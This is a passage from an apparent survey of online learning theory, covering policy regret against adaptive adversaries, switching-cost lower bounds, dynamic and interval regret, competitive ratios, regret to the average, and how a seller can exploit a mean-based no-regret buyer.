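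Policy regret needs a benchmark that has played $y$ since round 1. The two benchmarks can differ only in the first $m$ rounds of each block. After that, the adversary's memory contains nothing but $y$ in both cases, so the losses are the same. Each of those $m$ rounds changes the comparison by at most 1, which adds up to $Tm/\tau$ over all the blocks. A last, incomplete block can cost at most $\tau$, so

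$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

With longer blocks, moves from earlier blocks affect fewer rounds, but the algorithm also has fewer decisions to learn from. If $R(J)$ grows like $J^q$, the best block length is of order $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$, and the policy regret grows like $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For EXP3, $q = 1/2$, so the best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

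After a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so the regret per round is 0.001 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. A learner with $T^{2/3}$ regret needs a billion rounds to reach 0.001 per round.

The constants make both figures larger. With ten actions and $m = 1$, the best block length for EXP3 in a million rounds is about 44. The learner then makes 22,727 decisions, and the bound on its regret is about 67,800, or 0.068 per round. Plain EXP3 reaches the same bound per round after 10,000 rounds against an oblivious adversary.

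Blocks also change what EXP3 learns against tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move. With the payoffs used earlier and blocks of 44 rounds, a block of defection averages 1.09 per round after a block of cooperation and 1 otherwise. A block of cooperation averages 2.93 after a block of defection and 3 otherwise. EXP3 therefore learns that cooperating is better, whereas a learner that keeps its external regret low round by round ends up defecting. Pucci de Farias and Megiddo gave their experts longer and longer trials for the same reason.

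The learner doesn't have to know $m$, but knowing it allows a smaller bound. In the example with ten actions, a memory of ten rounds raises the bound to about 146,000 if the learner lengthens its blocks to 206 rounds, and to about 272,000 if it keeps them at 44. A learner that knows $m$ can also ignore the first $m$ losses of each block, and the ordinary algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries.

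### The price of finding out

In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether another method could beat $T^{2/3}$. With bandit feedback, no method can beat it by more than logarithmic factors, even if the adversary's only reaction is to add loss when the learner switches actions.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave the first version of the argument in their 2013 paper on switching costs. There are two actions, and each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk, so each round adds a new random step to the previous loss. The loss of action 2 follows the same walk, shifted up or down by $T^{-1/3}$ according to a coin toss before the game.

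In a game of a million rounds, the shift is 0.01. A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk, which contains no information about the shift. It gets information only when it switches, because the loss then changes by one random step plus or minus 0.01. The steps have a standard deviation of 1, so the learner needs on the order of $(1/0.01)^2 = 10{,}000$ switches to tell the actions apart, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it switches far less often, it has to guess which action is better, and on average it loses an extra 0.01 in half of the rounds, for a total of 5,000.

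The theorem gives a lower bound of $T^{2/3}/40$, which is only 250 at a million rounds and stays below $\sqrt{T}$ until about four billion rounds. The result therefore shows how fast regret must grow in the long run, but it only weakly limits what a learner can achieve in a game of ordinary length.

The construction also has a flaw, because a random walk typically strays about 1,000 from its starting point in a million rounds, while the losses in this theory normally stay between 0 and 1. Independent noise would stay in range, but the learner could average it out by playing each action for a long time, switching only once. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, found a process between these extremes. To get the value for round $t$, they write $t$ in binary, change its last 1 to a 0, and add a random step to the value from that earlier round. Round 180, for example,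 builds on round 176.

In a game of a million rounds, each value is then the sum of at most 20 steps, so small steps keep the losses in range. For any given moment, at most 20 later rounds build on a value from before it, so a single switch still reveals little. This gives a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the regret that blocks achieve.

Dekel and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with $\sqrt{T}$ regret to switch actions in almost a constant fraction of rounds. Plain EXP3 therefore can't keep its policy regret low without blocks if each switch adds 1 to the loss, which answers another question from 2012.

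With full information, the learner sees both losses without switching, and existing algorithms that rarely switch keep the regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ even with switching costs. Full information loses this advantage if the adversary remembers two earlier actions, because it can then impose the loss for each action one round late. The learner's current action then doesn't affect the current loss, so seeing the loss of every action reveals no more than seeing one. The table gives the growth rates, without logarithmic factors, that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compiled or proved for the best possible learner.

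| What the loss depends on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current action only | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Current action and a switching cost | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Current action and the one before, in any way | between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Current action and a fixed number (two or more) before it | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| All actions so far | $T$ | $T$ |

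"Full information" here means that the learner sees the loss each action would have brought in the current round, given its actual past actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible against any memory-bounded adversary if the learner also sees what the loss would have been after every other history. An investor who knows the broker's fee schedule has this additional information, but a buyer facing a supplier usually doesn't.

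### Opponents with aims of their own

The adversaries in these lower bounds are designed only to make learning hard. When two players both run stable no-regret algorithms, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) bound a player's policy regret by its external regret plus a second term. This term is proportional to how much the opponent's probabilities would change, summed over all rounds, if the player's last $m$ moves had been different. For Hedge and EXP3, the second term is at most of order $m\sqrt{T}$. With $m = 10$ and a million rounds, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

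Players with low external regret approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. In the same paper, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that players with low policy regret approach a *policy equilibrium*, which they define to allow for the others' responses to the switch. A policy equilibrium describes players by their reaction rules instead of their actions, and requires that no player could raise its long-run average payoff by playing one fixed action against the other player's rule.

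Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate are an example. If one switched to constant defection, its long-run average payoff would fall from 3 to 1, because the other would start defecting too. Their play is a policy equilibrium but not a coarse correlated equilibrium, since constant defection would yield 5 every round if the other player kept cooperating.

However, every coarse correlated equilibrium also arises from some policy equilibrium, including the one where both players always defect. Low policy regret therefore allows cooperation between two learners but doesn't ensure it. Two players running Hedge have low policy regret in this paper's sense but still end up defecting.

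### Comparing with strategies that react

Liu and colleagues want a measure that favours the better outcome more strongly. Their *repeated policy regret* compares a player's strategy with alternatives that can react to earlier moves. Two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret under this measure, because either could gain only by defecting in the last round.

A benchmark this rich needs limits, which Liu and colleagues find using a coin-guessing game. As in the bit-guessing game, an opponent can make the learner wrong at least half the time, while a benchmark strategy that could change freely between rounds would always be right. The benchmark strategies must therefore change only slowly.

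They also can't have perfect memory, because a strategy that remembers the whole history can count the rounds. A single fixed rule can then prescribe heads in round 17 and tails in round 18, and some rule of this kind will match any given sequence. The opponent's memory must also be imperfect, as the example with the two extra opening moves shows. If any of these three limits is missing, an opponent can force regret proportional to $T$.

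Liu and colleagues define imperfect memory using a number $\gamma$ below 1. Given the last $L$ rounds, earlier events may multiply the probability of any action by at least $1 - \gamma^{L+1}$ and at most $1/(1 - \gamma^{L+1})$. This is a strong condition. For $L = 0$ it covers the entire history, so with $\gamma = 1/8$ the past can make an action at most 8/7 times as likely as it would otherwise have been. Tit-for-tat violates the condition for every $\gamma$, since one move by the other player changes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

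Liu and colleagues give three ways to keep the regret low:

- One relies on a routine that can solve a hard, non-convex optimisation problem in every round, which may take too long to be practical.
- Another uses gradient descent on a simpler quantity, *local* repeated policy regret, for which the benchmark departs from the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. With two players, the guarantee requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. If each player has two actions, the bound also contains a factor of $4^{m+1}$, where $m$ is the number of past rounds that the method takes into account. That is 256 for three rounds and over a million for nine.
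- The remaining method treats the recent history as the state of a larger game. It requires opponents to change their strategies slowly and to give every action at least some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that moves at random 10 per cent of the time would qualify. If the total amount of change stays fixed, halving the regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The gradient method and the method based on recent history both use the opponents' full strategies after each round, not just their moves. This is similar to the extra information that brings the regret down to $\sqrt{T}$ against memory-bounded adversaries. A computer simulation can easily provide this information, but a human opponent is unlikely to.

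Liu and colleagues test the gradient method on the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each get 1 if both go for the stag and 0.5 if both go for a hare. If they choose differently, the one who went for the stag gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Both outcomes in which the hunters make the same choice are equilibria with zero external regret, although hunting the stag together gives each hunter twice as much. Going for the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 2/3, so a learner whose partner picks at random does better hunting hares.

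The experiment consists of 10,000 runs with random starting strategies. In each run, both players minimise local repeated policy regret for 100,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a memory of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues report that this makes the players settle more often on the stag, for a payoff of 1.0 each instead of 0.5. This is good evidence that the measure can help two learners cooperate when both use it, but it doesn't show how one such learner would do against one that uses another method.

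### Games with hidden states

Arora again obtains a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on policy regret in a 2026 paper on *partially observable Markov games*. In these games both players' moves change a state that neither sees fully, as when a security team and an attacker each know only part of what is happening on a network. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ moves each. Before each episode it chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act on whatever it observes. The adversary then responds to the learner's last $m$ policies by a fixed rule.

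The faster rate is possible because the adversary's rule is fixed, so data from the first episode still help the learner predict the adversary's response in the last. The adversary with the random walk could set new losses in every round, so old data soon stopped being useful.

Arora's algorithm works in epochs:

1. It fits a model of the game and of the adversary's rule to all the data so far, and keeps every model that fits almost as well as the best one.
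2. It finds the policy with the highest value under any of these models.
3. It plays this policy for $m - 1$ episodes and discards the data, so that the adversary's memory contains only this policy.
4. It continues with the policy for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
5. It ends the epoch early if the new data clearly contradict the model that recommended the policy.

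If no epoch ended early, 19 of them would cover a million episodes, compared with 22,727 blocks in the EXP3 example. The learner rarely has to wait for the adversary to adjust. The early stop is essential because, as Arora shows, the algorithm could otherwise stay with one badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of the game.

The method also works if the adversary's memory fades gradually instead of stopping after $m$ episodes. If the influence of a policy shrinks by 10 per cent each episode, about 145 warm-up episodes are enough in a million-episode game.

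The guarantee assumes that the adversary's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy, which excludes a supplier who walks away as soon as an offer falls a penny below some limit. It also assumes that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state and that the true model is among those the learner considers.

Arora also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of models. The proof recasts an ordinary bandit problem as a Markov game in which the adversary always makes the same move. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on $T$ and $d$, but the best dependence on $H$ and $m$ is still open. The algorithm would also be hard to run, because step 2 has to search over many models at once, and finding the best policy in a partially observable game is intractable in general even when the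 model is known.

### Is policy regret too demanding?

The argument for limiting the benchmark was that a target no learner can reach doesn't separate good learners from bad ones. The same argument could apply to policy regret when the adversary's memory is unlimited. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that researchers studying such adversaries use weaker measures, such as the competitive ratio, which divides the learner's loss by the loss of the best sequence of actions chosen with full foresight.

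The impossibility theorem rules out guarantees that hold against every adversary, but policy regret can still distinguish learners facing a particular one. Against tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperating has lower policy regret than always defecting. An engineer who can simulate the opponent can restart the game for each action, play that action throughout, and calculate policy regret directly. Policy regret also accurately describes the game decided by the first move, where the learner lost nearly everything and another constant action would have lost nothing. External regret is easy to keep at zero in that game only because it leaves out the first move's effect on later losses.

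The complaint is stronger when the learner needs a guarantee against an unknown opponent. In the example with ten actions and a million rounds, the block method's bound is ten times that of plain EXP3, so a learner that prepares for reactions has a much weaker guarantee than it could have had if the adversary turns out to be oblivious. The bound also gets worse quickly as the memory grows. With a memory of 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.68 per round even with the best block length, which is a weak guarantee when no loss exceeds 1.

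A learner can therefore realistically aim for small policy regret when reactions wear off quickly, as with commissions or a customer's brief annoyance at a new layout. If a supplier still remembers in December what happened in January, a useful guarantee requires some knowledge of how the supplier reacts, not just a bound on its memory.

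## Is the best fixed action the right benchmark?

Policy regret changes the history that a competitor faces, but in most of the results above the competitor still repeats a single action. Such a competitor can be very easy to match when conditions change. Suppose a game with two actions lasts 1,000 rounds. Action A loses 0 in each of the first 500 rounds and 1 in each of the last 500, and action B does the reverse. Either action loses 500 if played throughout. A learner that tosses a coin every round also expects to lose 500, so it has zero expected regret, but switching from A to B after round 500 would have lost nothing.

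Hedge does no better. With a learning rate suited to a game of this length, about 0.074, it loses about 10 in the first half while it shifts its weight to A. At the halfway point A is 500 points ahead, so Hedge still puts more weight on A in every remaining round and loses another 491. Its total loss is 500.5 and its regret is 0.5. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2022) concludes that regret is the wrong metric in changing environments because it "incentivizes static behavior".

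### Allowing a few switches

The simplest repair lets the benchmark switch actions up to $s$ times. *Switching regret* is then

$$L_{\text{learner}} - \min_{b_1,\dots,b_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(b_t),$$

where the minimum covers all sequences of actions with at most $s$ switches. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, divided the game into segments in this way and compared the learner with the best expert in each segment.

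Hedge's bound shows what this costs. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are 2,000 sequences with at most one switch: two that never switch, and two for each of the 999 moments at which a switch could happen. If each sequence counts as an expert, Hedge's regret against the best of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000 \ln 2000}{2}} \approx 62.$$

With $K$ actions and $s$ switches, the same argument gives regret that grows like $\sqrt{sT\ln(KT/s)}$.

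The trouble is the number of experts. With ten actions, ten switches and 10,000 rounds, there are about $10^{44}$ sequences. Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm, Fixed Share, gets nearly the same guarantee with one weight per action. It adds one step to Hedge:

1. After each round, the learner updates the weights as Hedge does and scales them to add up to 1.
2. It then takes a small share $\alpha$ of every weight and divides the proceeds equally among all $K$ actions.

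No action's probability can then fall below $\alpha/K$, so an action that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. In the 1,000-round game, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.27, Fixed Share loses about 26, mostly in the 20 or so rounds after the change. A theorem in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) guarantees that Fixed Share's regret against the best sequence with one switch is at most 68.

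An algorithm designed to handle changes has a weaker regret bound when none occur. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound against the best fixed action is 107. Fixed Share tuned for ten switches has a bound of about 404 against the best fixed action, and about 722 against the best sequence with ten switches.

As with the alternating colours, a defender of regret can reply that someone who expects changes should include changing strategies among the experts. But regret doesn't indicate how many changes to expect, and the guarantee depends heavily on that number.

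### Benchmarks that drift

Counting switches makes less sense when the learner chooses a point on a continuous scale, such as the setting of a heater, and the best setting drifts with the seasons. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced a measure for this case. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner's points $x_t$ with any sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$, and the bound depends on how far that sequence travels in total:

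$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t), \qquad P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Here $f_t$ gives the loss of each point in round $t$, and $P_T$ is the *path length*. If the benchmark's heater setting goes from 0 to 1 and back five times, the path length is 10, however gradual the changes are.

Zinkevich's learner uses gradient descent, which moves the setting by a small step after each round in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. If the loss is the distance between the learner's setting and the ideal one, both between 0 and 1, Orabona's version of the bound for step size $\eta$ is

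$$\frac{1 + 2P_T}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ this bound equals $\sqrt{T}\,(1+P_T)$. A larger step would follow a fast-moving benchmark better, and the best $\eta$ lowers the bound to $\sqrt{T(1+2P_T)}$. But that $\eta$ depends on $P_T$, which nobody knows beforehand.

*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) solved this problem with an algorithm called Ader. It runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combines them with a version of Hedge. A game of 10,000 rounds needs only eight copies. The paper also proved that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, the order Ader achieves. The table shows the bounds for the heater over 10,000 rounds.

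| Path length of the benchmark | Gradient descent, one step size | Gradient descent, path length known | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 365 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 458 | 840 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,418 | 2,273 |

The bound of 10,100 is uninformative because the learner can't lose more than 10,000 in this game. Ader's bounds are weaker than those of a learner that knows the path length, but they hold for all benchmark sequences at once. An engineer can therefore pick the most informative comparison after the game, without deciding in advance how much the benchmark may move.

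For curved losses, such as squared error, the best rate is $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$. In *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a simple way to reach this rate with algorithms designed for switching regret. A drifting benchmark can be replaced with a staircase that stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it and switches at most $P_T/\varepsilon$ times, but this can add up to about $\varepsilon$ to the loss in each round, which leads to regret of order $\sqrt{TP_T}$. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead use a random staircase whose average position equals the benchmark's in every round. With a curved loss, errors above and below the benchmark then largely cancel, and the added loss is only about $\varepsilon^2$ per round. For a million rounds and a path length of 10, this lowers the rate from about 3,160 to about 460, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner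 never has to construct the random staircase, because it is used only in the proof.

### Checking every stretch of the game

Another repair is to compare the learner with the best fixed action on every interval of rounds. The *interval regret* on an interval $I$ is the learner's loss during $I$ minus the loss of the best fixed action for $I$. In the 1,000-round game, Hedge's regret is 0.5 over all the rounds but 491 over the second half.

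Hazan and Seshadhri introduced this measure in 2007, under the name adaptive regret. For convex losses their bound was of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, whatever the length of the interval. In a game of 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is already 100, so the bound is no help on an interval of 100 rounds, where no learner can lose more than 100 anyway. In 2015 Daniely and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt{|I|}$, again up to logarithms, where $|I|$ is the length of the interval. The usual method runs copies of an ordinary algorithm on different lengths of recent history and combines their outputs. If the lengths double each time, about 14 copies are enough for 10,000 rounds.

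Guaranteeing low regret on every interval, rather than on just one, raises the regret bound only slightly. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, prove that any learner must have regret of order $\sqrt{|I|\ln(KT)}$ on some interval, compared with $\sqrt{|I|\ln K}$ for a single interval known in advance.

Low interval regret also implies low switching regret. If the benchmark switches $s$ times, the game splits into $s+1$ segments, and a learner with regret at most $\sqrt{|I|}$ on each segment $I$ has total regret at most $\sqrt{(s+1)T}$. Hazan's textbook describes interval regret as more general than dynamic regret. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, show that this does not always hold when the benchmark drifts. They construct games in which the learner's regret is at most $\sqrt{|I|}$ on every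 interval, but its dynamic regret is of order $P_T^{2/5}T^{3/5}$ instead of the optimal $\sqrt{P_TT}$.

This happens because the benchmark in their example keeps moving inside a round region. A fixed point can match it closely only over a short interval, and the regret allowances for many short intervals add up to a large total. A learner choosing among a finite list of experts doesn't have this problem, because its region has corners instead of a smooth edge. The gap is also modest in practice. For a path length of 1 and a million rounds, the two rates differ by a factor of about 4, ignoring constants. Wang, Zhao and Zhou also fix this by running the interval algorithm on a ball larger than the region and moving its choices back inside.

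### How much freedom can the benchmark have?

If the benchmark can change in every round, it becomes the clairvoyant from the bit-guessing game, and every learner's dynamic regret on coin-toss bits is $T/2$ on average. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) repeats the standard conclusion that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are unattainable without further assumptions.

The bounds above don't contradict this, because they become useless when the benchmark switches actions too often. With two actions and no limit on switches, there are $2^T$ possible sequences, and Hedge's regret bound against the best of them is about $0.59T$, a weaker guarantee than tossing a coin gives. The same counting argument guarantees regret of at most 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds if the benchmark switches at most 29 times, or about once every 345 rounds.

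Another approach is to limit how much the losses change, rather than the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that restarts gradient descent at intervals and has dynamic regret of order $T^{2/3}(V+1)^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the sum, over all pairs of consecutive rounds, of the largest change in any point's loss. In the 1,000-round game the losses change only once, so $V$ is 1. With coin-toss bits $V$ is about $T/2$, so the bound is of order $T$ and again useless.

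The best choice in every round may be a misleading benchmark even where a learner could do well against it. Suppose a treatment cures 70 per cent of patients, its alternative cures 30 per cent, and nothing distinguishes the patients beforehand. The best policy is always to give the better treatment, but a clairvoyant would give some patients the other one because it happens to suit them. These differences between patients are noise, and Zhang and colleagues warn that trying to match a benchmark that follows them leads to overfitting. A benchmark that can move only a little cannot follow most of the noise.

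Privacy requirements can also make a changing benchmark unreachable. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) studies learners that must protect the data behind each round's losses, such as medical records. The privacy condition limits how much a change in one round's data can affect the probability of anything the learner does, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more protection. If the benchmark may switch $S$ times in $T$ rounds and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{S/T}$, an adaptive adversary can force regret proportional to $T$. With four switches in 10,000 rounds, this threshold is 0.02. Against an oblivious adversary, sublinear regret is still possible for some values of $\varepsilon$ below the threshold.

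### Dividing by the cost of the best sequence

Computer scientists who study online algorithms often do use the unrestricted clairvoyant, but they compare by division. An algorithm has a *competitive ratio* of $c$ if, on every input,

$$\text{learner's cost} \;\le\; c \cdot \text{OPT} + \text{constant},$$

where OPT is the cost of the best sequence of actions chosen with full foresight.

In the bit-guessing game OPT is zero, so no finite ratio is possible. The ratio works better in problems where changing actions adds to the loss, so that the clairvoyant also incurs some, and where the learner sees each request before responding. A standard example is a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds $k$ of a program's $n$ pages. When the program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it and drop another. Daniely and Mansour report that the best deterministic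 rule has a ratio of $k$, while a randomised one achieves twice $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. For a cache of 100 pages, these ratios are 100 and about 10.4.

A ratio can be uninformative when even the best sequence has a high loss. If OPT is 400 in a game where no learner can lose more than 1,000, a ratio of 3 bounds the loss at 1,200, which rules nothing out. Regret of 50 against a fixed action that loses 450 would bound the loss at 500. But if OPT is 5 and every fixed action loses 500, the same ratio gives a much stronger bound than the same regret, 15 rather than 550.

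An engineer might therefore want both guarantees. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, argue that no algorithm can have both sublinear regret and a constant ratio. They study a learner that chooses a position each round and incurs a loss for both the position and the move. An operator who decides how many servers to run in a data centre faces this problem, because switching servers on and off has a cost. In this setting, gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ but no finite ratio, while another known algorithm has a ratio of 3 but linear regret.

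Part of the conflict comes from a difference in timing. In the usual definition of regret, the learner chooses its position before it sees the cost. In the usual definition of the competitive ratio, it sees the cost and then moves. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, moving the whole way costs 1, and position $x$ costs $20x$ in odd rounds and $20(1-x)$ in even ones. Any fixed position costs about 10 per round, while someone who always moves to the free end after seeing the cost pays only 1. Andrew and colleagues apply both measures to the same list of positions, but the ratio pairs each position with the cost of the round before. Consider three learners:

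- A learner that stays in the middle has no regret, but its ratio is 10.
- A learner whose positions suit the cost it has just seen has a ratio of 1. Under the timing used for regret, each position meets the opposite cost, so it pays 20 per round and has a regret of 10 per round.
- A learner whose positions suit the next cost has a regret of −10 per round, but its ratio is 21.

The ratio and the regret per round always add up to at least about 10 here, and steeper costs can raise that minimum without limit. This is an obstacle to proving both of the usual guarantees for one algorithm. It is less of a problem for a data centre operator, who faces only one of the two settings, either seeing demand before acting or not seeing it.

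If the learner has to move first under both measures, the difficulty is again that it lacks the clairvoyant's foresight. An adversary can always assign zero loss to whichever end is farther from the learner's average position. The learner then loses at least 10 per round and the clairvoyant at most 1, so no learner has a ratio below 10, whatever its regret.

For positions on a line, Andrew and colleagues offer a compromise between ratio and regret. Their algorithm moves less because it treats the penalty for moving as $\gamma$ times its true size. Its ratio is $1+\gamma$ and its regret is of order $T/\gamma$, as long as $\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 100 raises the ratio from 11 to 101 and lowers the regret from order 1,000 to order 100.

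### Can one algorithm have both guarantees?

Andrew and colleagues also claim that the conflict remains when, under both measures, the learner sees the cost before choosing and regret includes the cost of moving. Suppose the learner starts at position 0, which costs 1/2 per round while position 1 is free. If the learner begins to move, the adversary makes position 0 free again, and the learner has incurred a moving cost with no benefit. If it stays at position 0 for 80 rounds, its cost is 40, while the clairvoyant moves to position 1 and back at a total cost of 2. Repeating this many times seems to force either linear regret or a high ratio.

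Daniely and Mansour prove the opposite for the same timing. Given any algorithm with a competitive ratio $c$ in a problem with finitely many positions, they build one that keeps the ratio $c$ and also has regret of order $\sqrt{|I|}$, up to logarithms and the cost of moving, on every interval $I$. Their theorem covers a version of the game above with only the positions 0 and 1, so the two results can't both be right as stated. The gap appears to be in the earlier proof, which considers only learners whose regret isn't negative in any block of rounds. A learner that does better than position 0 in one block can make up for many small losses in others.

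Daniely and Mansour treat the original algorithm as one expert and fixed positions as the others. Their combined method has almost no regret against the original algorithm, so it preserves that algorithm's competitive ratio, and it has the usual $\sqrt{T}$ order of regret against the fixed positions. For a cache that holds $k$ of $n$ pages and receives $T$ requests, the regret on an interval $I$ is of order $k\sqrt{|I|\ln(nT)}$, so the guarantee is useful only on intervals longer than about $k^2\ln(nT)$. With a cache of 100 pages, 10,000 pages in all and a million requests, this threshold is about 230,000 requests, ignoring constants. The guarantee also requires an oblivious adversary.

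Both guarantees are therefore possible when the learner sees the loss before acting and the losses don't depend on its actions. If it can't see the loss first, the benchmark still has to be limited.

### Chasing the best can lose to the average

The objections so far have been that the best fixed action is too weak a benchmark. In *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2007) raise the opposite worry, that a learner pursuing the best expert can do worse than someone who didn't try to learn. An investor, for example, may want to do nearly as well as the best stock but would be annoyed to do worse than if they had held all the stocks equally.

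If one expert loses 1 in every odd round and another loses 1 in every even round, each has lost 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, so the best, worst and average losses are the same. Hedge starts with equal weights. After round 1 it puts slightly more weight on the expert that did better, which is the one that loses in round 2. The totals are then equal again and the pattern repeats. With the usual learning rate of 0.024, Hedge loses about 29 more than the worst expert, while choosing an expert by coin toss each round would give an expected loss of exactly 5,000.

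Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a wide class of algorithms, including Hedge, whose probabilities for two experts depend only on the difference between the experts' totals. For these algorithms, regret to the best expert multiplied by regret to the average is at least of order $T$ in the worst case. The proof uses two sequences:

1. One expert wins every round. Suppose the learner takes $\rho$ rounds to raise that expert's probability to 2/3. It loses at least 1/3 in each round before then, so its regret to the best expert is at least $\rho/3$.
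2. Since the probability started at no more than 1/2, it must have risen by at least $1/(6\rho)$ in some single round. The adversary plays up to that point, then alternates the winner so that the learner keeps making the same adjustment and reversing it. Each pair of rounds costs the learner at least $1/(6\rho)$ more than the average. At the end the adversary brings the two experts level. For long games the total is about $T/(12\rho)$.

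A learner that adapts slowly has high regret on the sequence with a constant winner, and one that adapts quickly has high regret on the alternating sequence. If $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, regret on each sequence is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Adding the average to the list as another expert doesn't help, even with a large starting weight. In Hedge's bound, a larger starting weight $\pi$ reduces only the term $\ln(1/\pi)/\eta$. The other term, $\eta T/8$, is about 29 in this example, the same amount by which Hedge's loss exceeds the average's.

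Their remedy, PhasedAggression, begins by copying the average almost entirely and becomes bolder only when one expert pulls ahead. Let $R$ be the regret bound of an ordinary algorithm such as Hedge:

1. The learner gives a share $1/R$ of its weight to the ordinary algorithm and the rest to the average.
2. When the best expert's lead over the average since the last restart reaches $2R$, the learner restarts the ordinary algorithm and doubles its share.
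3. This continues until the ordinary algorithm has all the weight.

Suppose the ordinary algorithm has a share of $8/R$. It can fall behind the average by at most $R$, so the learner can fall behind by at most 8 during this phase. Each earlier phase ended with the best expert $2R$ ahead of the average and the ordinary algorithm at most $R$ behind the best expert, so the algorithm finished at least $R$ ahead of the average. The phases with shares of $1/R$, $2/R$ and $4/R$ therefore gave the learner a lead of at least $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. This means the learner can't end up more than 1 behind the average, and the same bound holds in every phase.

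In exchange, the bound on regret to the best expert rises from $R$ to $2R(\log_2 R + 1)$. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, it goes from 59 to about 810. Some increase of this kind is inevitable, because Even-Dar and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the best expert must have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the average on some sequence. Most learners should probably not accept so large an increase to avoid falling about 29 behind the average. But the trade may suit an investor who has to explain any shortfall against the market average, or a hospital that already has a standard treatment and wants to try others without doing noticeably worse. The method works for any fixed mixture of experts, so the hospital can use its standard treatment in place of the average.

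## Can an opponent exploit a learner that has no regret?

Low regret guarantees a learner roughly its maximin value, but outside zero-sum games an opponent pursuing its own goals may be able to hold the learner close to that value. To do that, the opponent has to predict the learner's moves, which is easy with many standard algorithms because their moves depend almost entirely on how much each action has earned so far.

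### Learners that follow the totals

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call such algorithms *mean-based*. Let $S_t(a)$ be the total reward that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. An algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever

$$S_t(a) < S_t(b) - \gamma T$$

for some other action $b$, it takes $a$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as the game gets longer. Hedge and common versions of EXP3 qualify, and so does adding random noise to the totals and picking the highest. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions, Hedge gives an action that is 200 points behind a probability of less than 1 per cent.

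A large lead takes a long time to disappear, which is why Hedge did badly in the 1,000-round game where the better action changed halfway. That change was bad luck, but an opponent can cause one on purpose.

### Free at first, then expensive

Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item a day to the same buyer. Each day the item has a 50% chance of being worth 1/4 to the buyer, a 25% chance of being worth 1/2 and a 25% chance of being worth 1. The buyer knows each day's value and runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each of the three values. A seller who charges the same price every day can expect at most 1/4 per day, or 300 over 1,200 days.

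The buyer can bid 1 or stay out. The seller can do better by giving the item free to any bidder for the first 600 days and charging bidders 1 after that. In the first half, bidding builds up a large surplus in the buyer's totals, and the buyer keeps bidding until it is gone.

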